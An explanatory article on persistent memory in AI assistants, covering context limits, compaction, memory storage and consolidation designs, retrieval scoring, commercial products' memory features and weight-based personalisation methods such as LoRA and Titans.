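# Persistent memory in AI assistants and action over long, open-ended time spans

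## What is persistent memory, and what is expected of it?

Persistent memory in an AI assistant is information that outlasts the conversation it came from and can change what the assistant does later. For example, a user mentions in March that she cannot eat peanuts, and in October the assistant leaves them out of a recipe without a reminder. The language model cannot do this alone. Either software around the model has to store the fact and add it to the model's input when it is relevant, or someone has to change the model itself.

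### Why a model starts from nothing

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces another. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one; Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, estimates that an academic paper contains roughly 10,000 tokens. The output depends on the input text and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that ordinary use doesn't change. Suppose a program calls the model with the sentence "I can't eat peanuts" and calls it again a minute later with only "Suggest a snack". The model may well suggest peanut butter, because the second call doesn't include the first sentence and the weights haven't changed.

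Chat products hide this from users. Waites explains that the client software, the code that calls the model, keeps the conversation and sends all of it back with every new message. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, the hundredth call carries about 50,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together carry about 2.5 million. Some providers store the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it, which Waites says makes that part about ten times cheaper.

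The context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, is also limited in size, so even software that never deleted anything could not keep sending everything. In March 2026, Waites gave the size as 200,000 tokens for most current models and perhaps a million for the most advanced. Thirty academic papers would exceed the smaller window. A user who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with an assistant would fill it in 40 days and the larger one in 200.

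Compaction is one way around this limit. When the window is filling up, a supervising program has a model summarise the contents and replaces them with the summary. Waites set up a test in which this happened after a single message, then asked the agent whether it had been through a compaction. The agent could answer only from the text in its window. It said no, and explained the summary as a briefing that the system had supplied at the start. When Waites added one line to the input giving the number of past compactions, the same model answered correctly.

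### Persistent state and always-on agents

An agent is a model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools in a loop. The model writes a request, such as one to read a calendar. The surrounding software, called the harness, executes the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Developers usually build agents to run this loop for one task and then reset, so the agent loses whatever it found out during the task.

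*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on "always-on" agents, which it defines as agents whose behaviour depends on state they accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. An agent that runs once a day qualifies if it consults what it stored the day before, but running continuously is not enough if the agent wipes its state between requests. A real system must meet three conditions to fit the definition. The agent must keep its identity across restarts, so that it is recognisably the one that acted before; it must own durable state that it can alter; and it must be able to use that state in later action, which rules out a log that is never read back.

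Persistent state is everything that survives the end of a session and can affect what the assistant does later. It includes notes about the user, task lists, permissions, stored credentials, learned skills and, in some systems, changed weights. The memory record is the part of persistent state that holds what people said, what the agent did and what it inferred, stored outside the weights. Deleting something from the memory record may not remove related state elsewhere. For example, if a user tells an assistant to forget about a planned purchase, the assistant may delete the note but leave the scheduled task that will make the purchase in another file.

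The definition leaves out some things that people loosely call memory. A model with a year of chat pasted into its context window can answer questions about that year, but it retains nothing when the call ends. A system that looks up passages in a fixed library reads from the library but doesn't write to it. Ding and colleagues exclude both, but they include saved conversational memories, coding agents that retain a project's conventions, and calendar agents with stored conditions for acting.

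The ideas behind persistent memory are older than language models. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, for events tied to a time and place, from semantic memory, for facts remembered apart from the occasion of learning them. Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of human cognition, separated facts from procedural rules for doing things and built both into an explicit decision cycle. Ding and colleagues trace the vocabulary of present-day agents back to this work, partly through CoALA, a 2024 framework that applied it to language models. MemGPT, a system from the same period, borrowed instead from operating systems. It moved text between the model's context window and outside storage as a computer moves data between fast and slow memory. Consumer assistants later adopted persistent memory too. In June 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything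 about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI was extending a new version of ChatGPT's memory, called "dreaming", which also revises old memories as time passes.

### Three lengths

People apply the phrase "long-horizon" to memory, to forecasting and to agents, and it blurs three quantities that can vary separately.

Record length is how far back the stored material reaches. For example, an assistant helping to plan a walking holiday might draw on a remark made eighteen months ago about a bad knee.

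Forecast distance is how far ahead a prediction reaches, in events or in time. Suppose someone about to send a builder a low offer asks the assistant what will happen. The assistant predicts that the builder will refuse, propose a price in between, and then start two weeks late. That prediction reaches three events and perhaps two months ahead.

Running time is the clock time from when an agent starts a task to when it stops. If an agent is told to buy a train ticket once the price falls below a limit, and it checks the price every morning for six weeks, its running time is six weeks.

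The ticket agent needs almost no record and forecasts nothing. A shopping assistant that reorders the usual groceries may use five years of purchase records to plan only the next order, and finish in seconds. The research organisation METR measures a different "time horizon", based on how long a human expert would need for a task. An agent may finish a day of expert work in far less than a day.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used both kinds of time in an August 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025). He called AI systems superhuman on one-minute tasks and a long way from thousand-hour ones, measuring the tasks in human working time. He also imagined a future model that looks for a cancer treatment. It orders nine laboratory experiments, waits two months for the cells to grow, reads the results and asks for one more experiment.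 Those two months are running time, and the model is idle for nearly all of it. The hard part is forecasting, since the model has to pick experiments and molecules whose effects nobody has yet seen.

### The argument in three links

The case for expecting a great deal from persistent memory joins the three lengths into a chain.

The first step is the claim that a longer record of a person's dealings improves prediction of what follows. For that to hold, the past has to contain information about the future that the model lacks from its general training. The person also has to be stable enough for last year's behavior to be relevant to this year's, and the assistant has to find the relevant line among thousands and give it the right weight. In the same interview, Altman told a story that is consistent with this claim. A friend who used ChatGPT heavily had it take several personality tests as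 if it were him, and it got the same scores he had, although he had hardly ever talked to it about his personality. This is a single secondhand anecdote, and describing someone's personality is different from predicting a specific decision, such as whether he will accept a job offer in April.

Better prediction improves an assistant's actions only when it changes what the assistant chooses to do. Suppose an assistant books dinner for a user who prefers seven o'clock on 60% of evenings and eight o'clock on the rest. With no further information, it books seven every time and is right 60% of the time. Suppose it then learns from its record that the user prefers eight with a probability of 70% after late meetings, which fall on half of all days, and seven with a probability of 90% on other days. If it books accordingly, it is right 80% of the time. But if it had learned only to divide the evenings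 into two equal groups, one with a 55% preference for seven and the other with 65%, its forecasts would be more accurate, yet it would still book seven every night and be right 60% of the time. To choose better, the assistant must also have a better option available and know what the user counts as a good outcome.

Finally, an agent with no set end can learn by acting on its predictions, seeing the results and doing better next time. To do this, it has to receive the results, which often arrive slowly or not at all, and work out which of its actions produced them. It then has to store the lesson in its persistent state in a form that later steps will use. As in any learning by trial, the agent sees the outcome only of the action it took. An assistant that always books seven, for example, won't find out how eight would have gone unless it sometimes tries eight or asks.

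If all of this works, the results add to the record and the chain starts again from a better position. This feedback is why some people expect the benefits of memory to compound, unlike a one-off gain in convenience. A break at any link stops the compounding, but the earlier links keep their value, so an assistant that forecasts well but never acts is still a useful adviser.

### What OpenAI expects

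At an event in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman described his ideal as "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context" (Sequoia Capital, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*). The context would hold every conversation, book and email from a person's life. A trillion tokens is a hundred million academic papers by Waites's estimate, and a million times the largest context window Waites mentions. Altman said this was not yet possible. In December 2025 he predicted that the next big breakthrough would come when AI gains "infinite, perfect memory" (The Independent, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough*). He said OpenAI was working towards that point in 2026, and described current memory as "very crude, very early".

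On action, Barchart quotes his 2025 description of a ChatGPT that "will be running all the time, it'll be looking at all your stuff", and that will know when to message its user and when to act on the user's behalf. OpenAI took a modest step in this direction in September 2025 with Pulse, a feature that delivered regular personal updates. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* also described future systems that would plan and act so that "progress happens even when you are not asking". The company later announced that it was retiring Pulse and moving daily briefings into scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the reason was that proactive features are most useful when they are personalised, geared to action and steerable by the user.

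Altman still held the larger expectation in 2026, when he named "constantly running proactive AI" as the phase to prepare for after chat and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*. In August he spoke of an assistant that records every call and has "the perfect context of your whole life", possibly within six months. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) adds that he said users would control what it can see and that it would carry out tasks only with their authorisation. If this is the same goal he had set for 2026, the date had moved to about February 2027.

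These are forecasts by the head of the company that sells the product. Altman talks about how much the assistant will remember and how constantly it will run. He says much less about how well it will predict, which is the step between memory and action, though an assistant that "knows when" to interrupt someone has to predict what that person would want. His interviewer came closer to the whole argument. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, suggested that ChatGPT could remember the decisions a user had brought to it, consider how they turned out and advise on current ones, though the user would still be the one to act.

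### Memory as a convenience

Someone could believe all of these product plans and still expect them to add little beyond comfort. On this view, memory saves the user from repeating herself and makes the assistant's tone more familiar, but the model can do no more than it could after training. Altman's own remarks partly support this. In his ideal system the weights never change, and he expects everyone to use the same underlying model with different context added. Part of his evidence that ChatGPT's memory matters is that a free account without his history "feels really, really different", which describes the experience of using it rather than its abilities. In June 2026 he told CNBC (2026) that models do not handle long-term, complex task supervision well at all, and a fuller record of the user's emails would not obviously fix that. OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to build deep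 memory even if it added nothing to ability, because, as Kantrowitz points out, a bot that remembers everything is hard to leave.

Memory can also do harm. For an ideal reasoner, extra information that takes no resources to obtain or use never lowers the expected value of the best choice, because the reasoner can ignore it. Real models fall short of this ideal. Ding and colleagues cite findings that models underuse material in the middle of a long input, and that some systems designed to learn from experience eventually performed worse over long runs than a baseline with no memory.

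Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "ability". An accountant who has ten years of a client's files is no better at accounting than she would be without them, and would do no better on an examination. But she will probably prepare that client's tax return better than an equally good accountant who has never seen the files. The convenience view is well supported for the examination, and an experiment can test its prediction about the tax return by giving one model the same tasks with and without the record.

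## How is a lasting record built from conversations?

A user who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with an assistant accumulates about 1.8 million tokens in a year, nearly twice the one-million-token context window that Google lists for its Gemini plans. The other data an assistant could use may be even larger. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how Gemini handles personal data, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the window by orders of magnitude.

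A conversation history that fits in the model's context window still takes a lot of computation to process. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Memory* that this computation grows with the square of the input's length, and that models often reason well over only a fraction of the advertised window. Most developers therefore keep a record outside the model, without changing its weights, and send only the part that a request needs.

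Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop in which a system writes to its memory, manages the contents and reads from them. In symbols:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a message. The function R retrieves the relevant part of the memory M, and the model π uses that part, the input and the current goals g to choose an action a. The function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, any feedback o and any reward r. Du warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps, because later actions depend on the updated memory.

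The running example is adapted from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory. In May, a user tells her assistant that she is going to Singapore for work in July and will have a few days free at the end. When she asks for an itinerary in June, the assistant should use that remark. In August, she is back home in Leeds and asks for a takeaway that is still open. By then, the remark in its original form can no longer help and could mislead the assistant.

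### Deciding what to write

The simplest policy is to save information only when the user asks, for example by saying "remember this". The assistant then loses anything the user doesn't think to flag.

Another policy is to give the model tools for saving notes and let it choose what to save. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) describes a small test of this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The company's engineers asked the agent to recommend a free weather service for a project called Beacon, then opened a new session and asked it to continue. The agent had saved names and preferences during testing but nothing about Beacon, and it replied that it had no record of the project. The engineers then repeated the test with Mem0, an add-on that runs a separate extraction step after every turn, and the agent resumed the project and got a program working. One task in two configurations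 shows that a model can fail to save something obvious, but gives little idea of how often that happens.

Extraction after every turn takes more computation. Omri and colleagues note that systems which reduce a history to separate facts need much shorter prompts to answer a question, but use orders of magnitude more model input to build the record. A system can avoid this by storing everything unchanged, which loses nothing at this stage but leaves all the sorting to the search. Developers can also train a model to manage its own memory. Du describes Agentic Memory, a 2026 system that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to store, retrieve, update, summarise or discard information. The training is expensive, but the model learned, for example, to summarise before its context window was full.

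The system must also choose how much of a conversation to store in each entry. If it stores single messages, and the user mentioned her trip by answering "July, probably" to a question, the entry is useless without the question. If it stores whole sessions, the trip may sit among forty messages about a spreadsheet. A good system also converts relative dates when it writes an entry. If the user says "next month" in June 2026, it records "July 2026", because "next month" would mean August to anyone reading the entry in July.

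### Four ways to store one remark

A list of extracted facts is the most compact form. Mem0 has a model rewrite each turn as short, separate statements, so the remark becomes "Going to Singapore for work in July 2026". These take up little of the context window, but they omit the surrounding conversation, including whether she was certain about the dates. Microsoft's *Memora*, which presents a rival design, calls such entries brittle and isolated.

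A passage store keeps the original text, cut into chunks. For each chunk, the software computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Agent memory*, Rijo (2026) gives the example of a search for "budget pacing" that finds a note about "daily spend limits". The store doesn't record the links between events, so, as Du notes, it can be used to find the text most similar to a query but not to determine what caused what.

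A knowledge graph stores people, places and things as points and the relations between them as links. If the links carry dates, the software can work out where the user was on 20 July by checking which of her "is in" links covers that day. However, designers usually have to decide in advance which kinds of link exist. If they provided only for places and dates, the graph can't record her wish for a hotel with strong air conditioning.

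Plain files are the easiest form for people to inspect. OpenClaw's agent writes lasting facts to a file called MEMORY.md and keeps a separate file of notes for each day. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers developers a similar tool. Claude checks a memory directory before it starts a task and requests that files be created, changed or deleted, and the developer's application makes the changes. With plain files, the quality of the record depends on how well the agent organizes and updates them. Rijo reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file at the start of a session. A note further down has no effect unless the agent looks for it.

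The differences show most clearly when a fact changes. Suppose the user had written in June that the trip had moved to September:

| Form | Entry after the remark in May | After the change in June |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | "Going to Singapore for work in July 2026" | A model overwrites the entry, and the old plan disappears |
| Passages | Her original message, with its date | Both messages remain, and a search may return either |
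| Dated graph | A link from her to Singapore, covering July 2026 | The software can close the old link and add a new one, keeping both |
| Plain files | A line under "Travel" | The agent edits the line, if it opens the right file |

Du writes that production systems usually combine several forms of memory. MemGPT, for instance, keeps a small set of notes in the context window and stores a searchable log of past messages and a larger archive outside it.

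### Merging and updating

When a new fact arrives, Mem0 looks up related entries and has a model choose whether to add the fact, update an entry or delete one. Errors at this step destroy information. For example, if the user plans a second trip to Singapore and the model mistakes it for the first, the record ends up with only one trip. Systems that do little or no maintenance avoid this risk, but their memory accumulates indefinitely. Omri and colleagues found that this is common.

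This kind of updating starts with new text, but an entry can become false without any. A user who is travelling in July may not tell the assistant when the trip ends, so a rule that runs only when a new fact comes in would leave the trip recorded as current.

Consolidation deals with this through a background process that rereads the record. In OpenAI's version, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The assistant can still use the entry later, for example when she asks which of her past hotels had decent air conditioning, but the entry no longer implies anything about where she is.

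Anthropic offers consolidation to developers who run agents on its platform, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, agents add to memory in small pieces as they work, and over many sessions the store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A "dream" takes an existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. Over minutes or a few hours, it writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated values replaced. It never alters the original, so a developer can discard a bad rewrite, but only if someone checks the new store and notices the problem.

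Consolidation can also turn events into general statements. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system concludes that she prefers the day first. *Generative Agents* (2023), which described 25 simulated characters in a small town, introduced an influential version called reflection. Each character's program kept a log of observations and rated the importance of each one. Whenever the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the program gave a language model the 100 latest records and asked it for three questions that they could answer. The program then searched the log for material on each question and had the model write down conclusions, citing the records that supported them.

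Reflections helped the model answer a question about one character, Klaus. When asked whom Klaus would choose to spend an hour with, the model had only raw observations at first and picked Wolfgang, the neighbour Klaus met most often but barely knew. With reflections in the log, including one about Klaus's passion for research, it picked Maria, who shared that interest. The citations linking reflections to observations are also worth copying, because a reader can't tell from a bare statement such as "prefers quiet restaurants" whether it is based on ten dinners or on a single evening when the user had a headache.

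### Finding the right memory

A user's message is often a poor query for searching memory. In Du's example, "Why did that crash?", the useful record is a log from two sessions earlier that may share no words with the question. In the Singapore example, "Find me a takeaway that's still open" doesn't mention a place, though the answer depends on one. Some systems have a model rewrite the message as a better query, or run several searches and merge the results, but each extra step adds delay.

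The system then has to rank what it finds. *Generative Agents* did so with a sum of three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the memory is stored, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up at the top. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program rescales each quantity across all memories to run from 0 to 1, then adds the three together. Each term can have a different weight, but the program set all three weights to 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

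Suppose the user asked for a dinner recommendation while she was in Singapore, and the system stored that as well. Three days later she is home and asks for a takeaway. Two memories compete. Assume that across the whole store recency runs from 0 to 1, importance from 1 to 10 and similarity from 0.10 to 0.90:

| | "She is in Singapore and wants dinner" | "She lives in Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieval | 72 | 400 |
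| Recency | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Importance (rating, then rescaled) | 3 → 0.22 | 6 → 0.56 |
| Relevance (similarity, then rescaled) | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Score | 1.77 | 1.29 |

The stale memory ranks well above the Leeds memory. If there is room for only one, the model recommends restaurants in Singapore. If there is room for ten, it probably receives both and has to resolve the contradiction. If neither were retrieved, the Leeds memory would overtake the stale one after about 16 days, as the difference in recency faded. But recency is measured from the last retrieval, so each time the system uses the stale memory, it makes that memory recent again. Weighting importance more heavily would fix this case, but none of the three numbers measures whether a memory is still true. The system therefore also needs consolidation to rewrite the entry as "She was in Singapore in July 2026", which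 does little harm when retrieved.

### Filling the context window

The system must place whatever it retrieves in the model's input, where it takes up space and attention. Some products load a standing summary of the user into every conversation, so the model always has it, but the summary uses tokens each time. A 2,000-token profile sent with 50 requests a day uses 100,000 tokens daily. Other products let the model search when it identifies a need, which uses fewer tokens but fails when the model doesn't detect that something relevant exists.

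Accurate memories can make an answer worse. Venkatachary describes a problem Google calls "tunnel vision," in which Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or recommend only running socks to someone with an upcoming marathon. A system that retrieves fewer memories avoids some of these mistakes but more often misses preferences that matter.

Compaction addresses a different shortage of space, which develops within a single long run. According to AWS's *Compaction*, Amazon's cloud service writes a summary for Claude models once the input passes a set number of tokens. If a run reaches 200,000 tokens, replacing them with a 5,000-token summary frees 195,000 tokens.

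Developers have some control over what compaction keeps. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that they can choose when to compact a conversation, keep the latest turns word for word and write their own instructions for the summary. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item, so developers cannot read it to check whether a particular instruction is still there.

Repeated compaction loses details from a history, which Du calls summarisation drift. In his example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week its 350 turns have been through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive one round but be gone by the third. If each round independently keeps a given detail with a probability of 80%, the detail has a 51% chance of surviving three rounds. Rare but important details are the most likely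 to be lost, because summaries favour what comes up often.

Compaction shortens text so that one run can continue. Consolidation also shortens text, but it draws on many conversations to prepare for future ones. A compaction summary is lost when its session ends unless the harness saves it. OpenClaw therefore has its agent write important facts to the memory files just before each compaction, and Du recommends keeping the raw records in an outside store as well.

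### Forgetting

Systems forget on purpose in several ways. According to Rijo, Amazon's AgentCore Memory keeps raw conversation events for 30 days by default. A fixed limit is predictable and takes little computation, but it deletes a dinner order and an allergy together if the user mentioned both on the same day. Ranking by recency keeps the old entry but makes it harder to find. Consolidation drops whatever the model judges unimportant, and a wrong judgement may go unnoticed until the detail is needed.

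Users can delete entries too, though related copies may survive elsewhere. For the trip, it makes sense to discard the flight number, which is worthless by August, but keep the fact that she can't sleep without air conditioning, which may be useful for years.

### How ChatGPT's memory changed

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, after tests that Rijo dates to February. ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. OpenAI compares the result to talking to someone who "took a few notes" and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date, so a user who had mentioned being in Singapore could still get suggestions for Singapore after going home.

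In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a background process that drew on the user's chat history, so users no longer had to make an explicit request. It ran alongside the saved notes because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to use on its own.

*ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 4 June 2026) describes a system that bases all of ChatGPT's memory on dreaming. OpenAI designed the system to carry facts forward, follow preferences and keep up with the passage of time, and reports gains on its own tests of each. Paying users in the United States received it first.

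OpenAI also says that it cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the memories are, but it matters for the design because background consolidation uses computing power even for people who never come back to benefit from it. A product with hundreds of millions of users can reread their histories only if each rereading takes little computing power.

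ChatGPT users can correct the record through a page that summarizes the stored memories. They could miss an error in a detail that the summary leaves out.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's consumer product has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude's earlier memory summarised a user's conversations and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. Since 25 August 2026, the date given in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), Claude has written short topic files during the chat, so the next conversation can use the July trip straight away. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that users can read, edit or delete each file. By default Claude doesn't store health, religion, politics and similar subjects, so a user with a gluten allergy has to change a setting before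 Claude will remember it.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that, for paying users, Claude can also search the text of past chats, which may recover details that the files leave out. Updating the files during a chat lacks some benefits of rewriting them periodically. If the user never mentions the Singapore trip again, the file may still describe it as it did in May, and Claude then has to infer from the date that the trip is over.

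Google's Personal Intelligence feature uses records that already exist. With the user's permission, it searches Gmail, Photos and other Google services, so Gemini can find the trip in a hotel booking that she never mentioned in a chat. Google says that Gemini determines for each prompt whether past chats or connected apps would help. A technique called "context packing" then selects and condenses the material to fit the context window. If she asks for restaurants near her hotel, that material might include the reservation, her arrival time and the places where she has eaten before.

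A record that people created for other purposes is easy to misread. Venkatachary lists Gemini's known faults. It may treat a confirmation email as proof that an event took place, even if the user later cancelled. It can also place an upcoming deadline in the past, mistake a gift purchase for the buyer's own taste, and repeat a suggestion that the user has already corrected. In November 2026, Google began offering a page where people can check some of what Gemini remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a list of details sorted into categories such as work and relationships, with editing controls and a history of changes.

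Memora, published research code from Microsoft Research, is meant to avoid a choice between storing short facts and storing full passages. Each entry has a label of six to eight words and a separate body that can be as detailed as necessary. The software computes an embedding for the label, and searches never match the body directly. In the example, the label might be "Work trip to Singapore in July 2026", while the body holds the dates, the free days and the hotel requirements. When she changes her plans, the system merges the change into the same entry. Extra tags called cue anchors, such as "hotel with strong air conditioning", provide other ways to find the entry.

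A model can search in several rounds, following tags from one entry to another and deciding when to stop. Microsoft reports that on long test conversations, Memora stored 344 entries per conversation, compared with 651 for Mem0, and used up to 98% fewer tokens than sending the full history. An entry's body preserves detail that a list of facts would drop, but if a detail appears in neither the label nor a tag, a search can find it only by reaching the entry for some other reason.

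## Can a model learn from its users by changing its weights?

The systems in the previous section store memories as text and leave the model's weights unchanged. Text suits facts such as a flight date or an allergy, but it is a poor way to store a skill, such as writing an email that a user's colleagues would believe she wrote. A page of advice about her style doesn't enable a model to reproduce it. Text also misses habits she has never described and patterns that no single event reveals. Suppose she declines slightly more meetings in the week after a trip. The evidence is spread across 3,000 calendar entries, none of which records the habit, and a search that returns ten of them won't reveal it. A consolidation process could write the pattern down, but only if the model detects it.

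During training, by contrast, each example changes the weights slightly, so a model can learn from thousands of examples a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. Some researchers therefore want models to learn from experience by updating their weights. LongNAP, a system covered in a later section, predicts a person's next actions better after training on that person's data.

### Training on one person's data

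The most direct method is to continue the model's training on one user's text. The model predicts each next token in the messages she has written, and the software adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens she actually used. After enough messages, the output shifts towards her vocabulary and habits. But each user then needs her own copy of the model. A copy with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes.

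An adapter avoids the copy. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W, one of the model's weight matrices, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can be added to W as a correction, but it can change W in only eight independent directions.

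*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with prompts on three classification tasks, such as choosing the tag a particular user would give a film. The plain model was right 50.5% of the time on average. It reached 56.8% with an adapter trained on the user's history, and 57.5% with the whole history in its prompt. The adapter was much faster, taking 36 milliseconds per answer compared with 462 for the prompt. Results also vary by task. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), which used another model, found that private adapters were more accurate than retrieved history at choosing film tags (61.9% to 55.2%) but slightly less accurate at sorting news (80.1% to 81.7%).

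Sui and colleagues found that adapters trained separately for different users have much in common. Thirty-two directions of change learned from one group of users, under 1% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. The team's system, LINEUP, keeps a shared bank of corrections, selects from it using the user's history and the current request, and trains only eight numbers for each person. It beat both private adapters and retrieval on all six tasks.

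Overall scores can hide an adapter's weaknesses. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained adapters on the writing of 50 authors and tested them on unseen passages. The adapters typically raised the probability of the author's next token by a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of 1.06 for retrieval. Deng then asked about the histories of 50 invented users, including things that a user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. When instructed to admit finding nothing relevant, the retrieval system correctly reported the absence 99% of the time. The adapters did so 8.7% of the time without an instruction and 53.3% with a similar one. When Deng repeated the tests on Llama 3.1, the adapters' advantage in style disappeared and their disadvantage on missing facts grew.

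### Layers that update as the model reads

Adapters learn in a separate training run. Test-time training instead changes some of the weights while the model processes its input. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a small extra neural network for this purpose. If M stands for that network's weights, the model updates them at each token x as follows:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

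Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The model converts the token into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The loss ℓ measures how far the memory network's output for k is from v, so reducing the loss stores the association between k and v.

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in M that increases the loss fastest, and subtracting it moves M towards storing the pair. Behrouz and colleagues use the gradient as a measure of surprise. If the network already predicts v well, the gradient is small and M barely changes. θ sets how much this momentary surprise affects the update.

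S is the total update, which includes a fraction η of the previous update. When η is close to 1, a surprising token also strengthens the memory of the tokens just after it, even if they are predictable. When the subject changes, the model can set η near 0 to drop the previous update.

α is a forgetting gate between 0 and 1. At 0 the network keeps everything it has stored, and at 1 it wipes the old contents.

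For example, let M be a single number that multiplies the key, starting at 0. The key is 1, the value is 2, θ and α are 0.1 and η is 0.5. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4, so S is 0.4 and M becomes 0.4. If the same pair comes again, the gradient shrinks to −3.2. S is now 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52, and M becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.52 = 0.88. The output is now closer to 2, so the pair is less surprising.

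In the real system, the model computes α, η and θ from each token, using settings it learned in ordinary training. It reads from the memory by passing a query through the network without changing M.

Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* explains a large gradient as a sign that the input is unexpected and important. But for a personal assistant, the unexpected inputs aren't always the important ones. A pasted error log is full of unexpected tokens that will never matter again, while a user's daily breakfast order is predictable but useful to remember.

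The Titans models had up to 760 million weights, and the design handled inputs of more than two million tokens. The tests measured memory within one long input. For a model to remember a user from month to month, the provider would have to save that user's version of M after each session and load it for the next. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the design, confirmed that the memory reduces the information lost when a model reads in chunks. But it also found that updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed fixed wasn't enough for meaningful learning.

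Later designs let more of the model change. In Titans, training fixes the conversion of tokens into keys and values. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called Hope, in which those conversions, the learning rate and the forgetting gate are themselves memories that update during reading. Hope passes the result through a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while slow ones hold knowledge for longer. On three text-classification tests in which new categories kept arriving, Hope was more accurate than both rival continual-learning methods and a model given the examples in its context. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a consolidation phase to Hope, in which the model acts as its own teacher.

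*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating a model, including In-place TTT, a form of test-time training that discards its changes after each input. In-place TTT's scores stayed flat or fell as an eight-billion-parameter model moved through new tasks. The method can help with a long document, but it can't accumulate information about a user because its updates don't carry over to the next input.

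### Catastrophic forgetting

Many pieces of knowledge share the same weights, so learning one can damage another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a tiny model scores how much a user wants a quiet restaurant. It adds a weight for "dinner" and a weight for "with colleagues" whenever they apply, and both start at 0. It first learns that she wants quiet, a score of 1, at dinner with colleagues, so training raises both weights to 0.5. Then it learns that she doesn't care about quiet, a score of 0, when she dines alone. Only the dinner weight applies, so training lowers it to 0. This also lowers the score for dinner with colleagues from 1 to 0.5, which undoes half of the first update.

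A dinner weight of 0 and a colleagues weight of 1 would fit both lessons exactly. Training did not reach those weights because nothing in the second lesson required changing the colleagues weight. Replay, which mixes old examples with new ones, would reach them. If designers instead protect the old lesson by stopping the dinner weight at 0.25, dinner with colleagues scores 0.75, but the model has only half learned the second lesson. This is the tension between stability, which preserves what a model has learned, and plasticity, which lets it learn new things.

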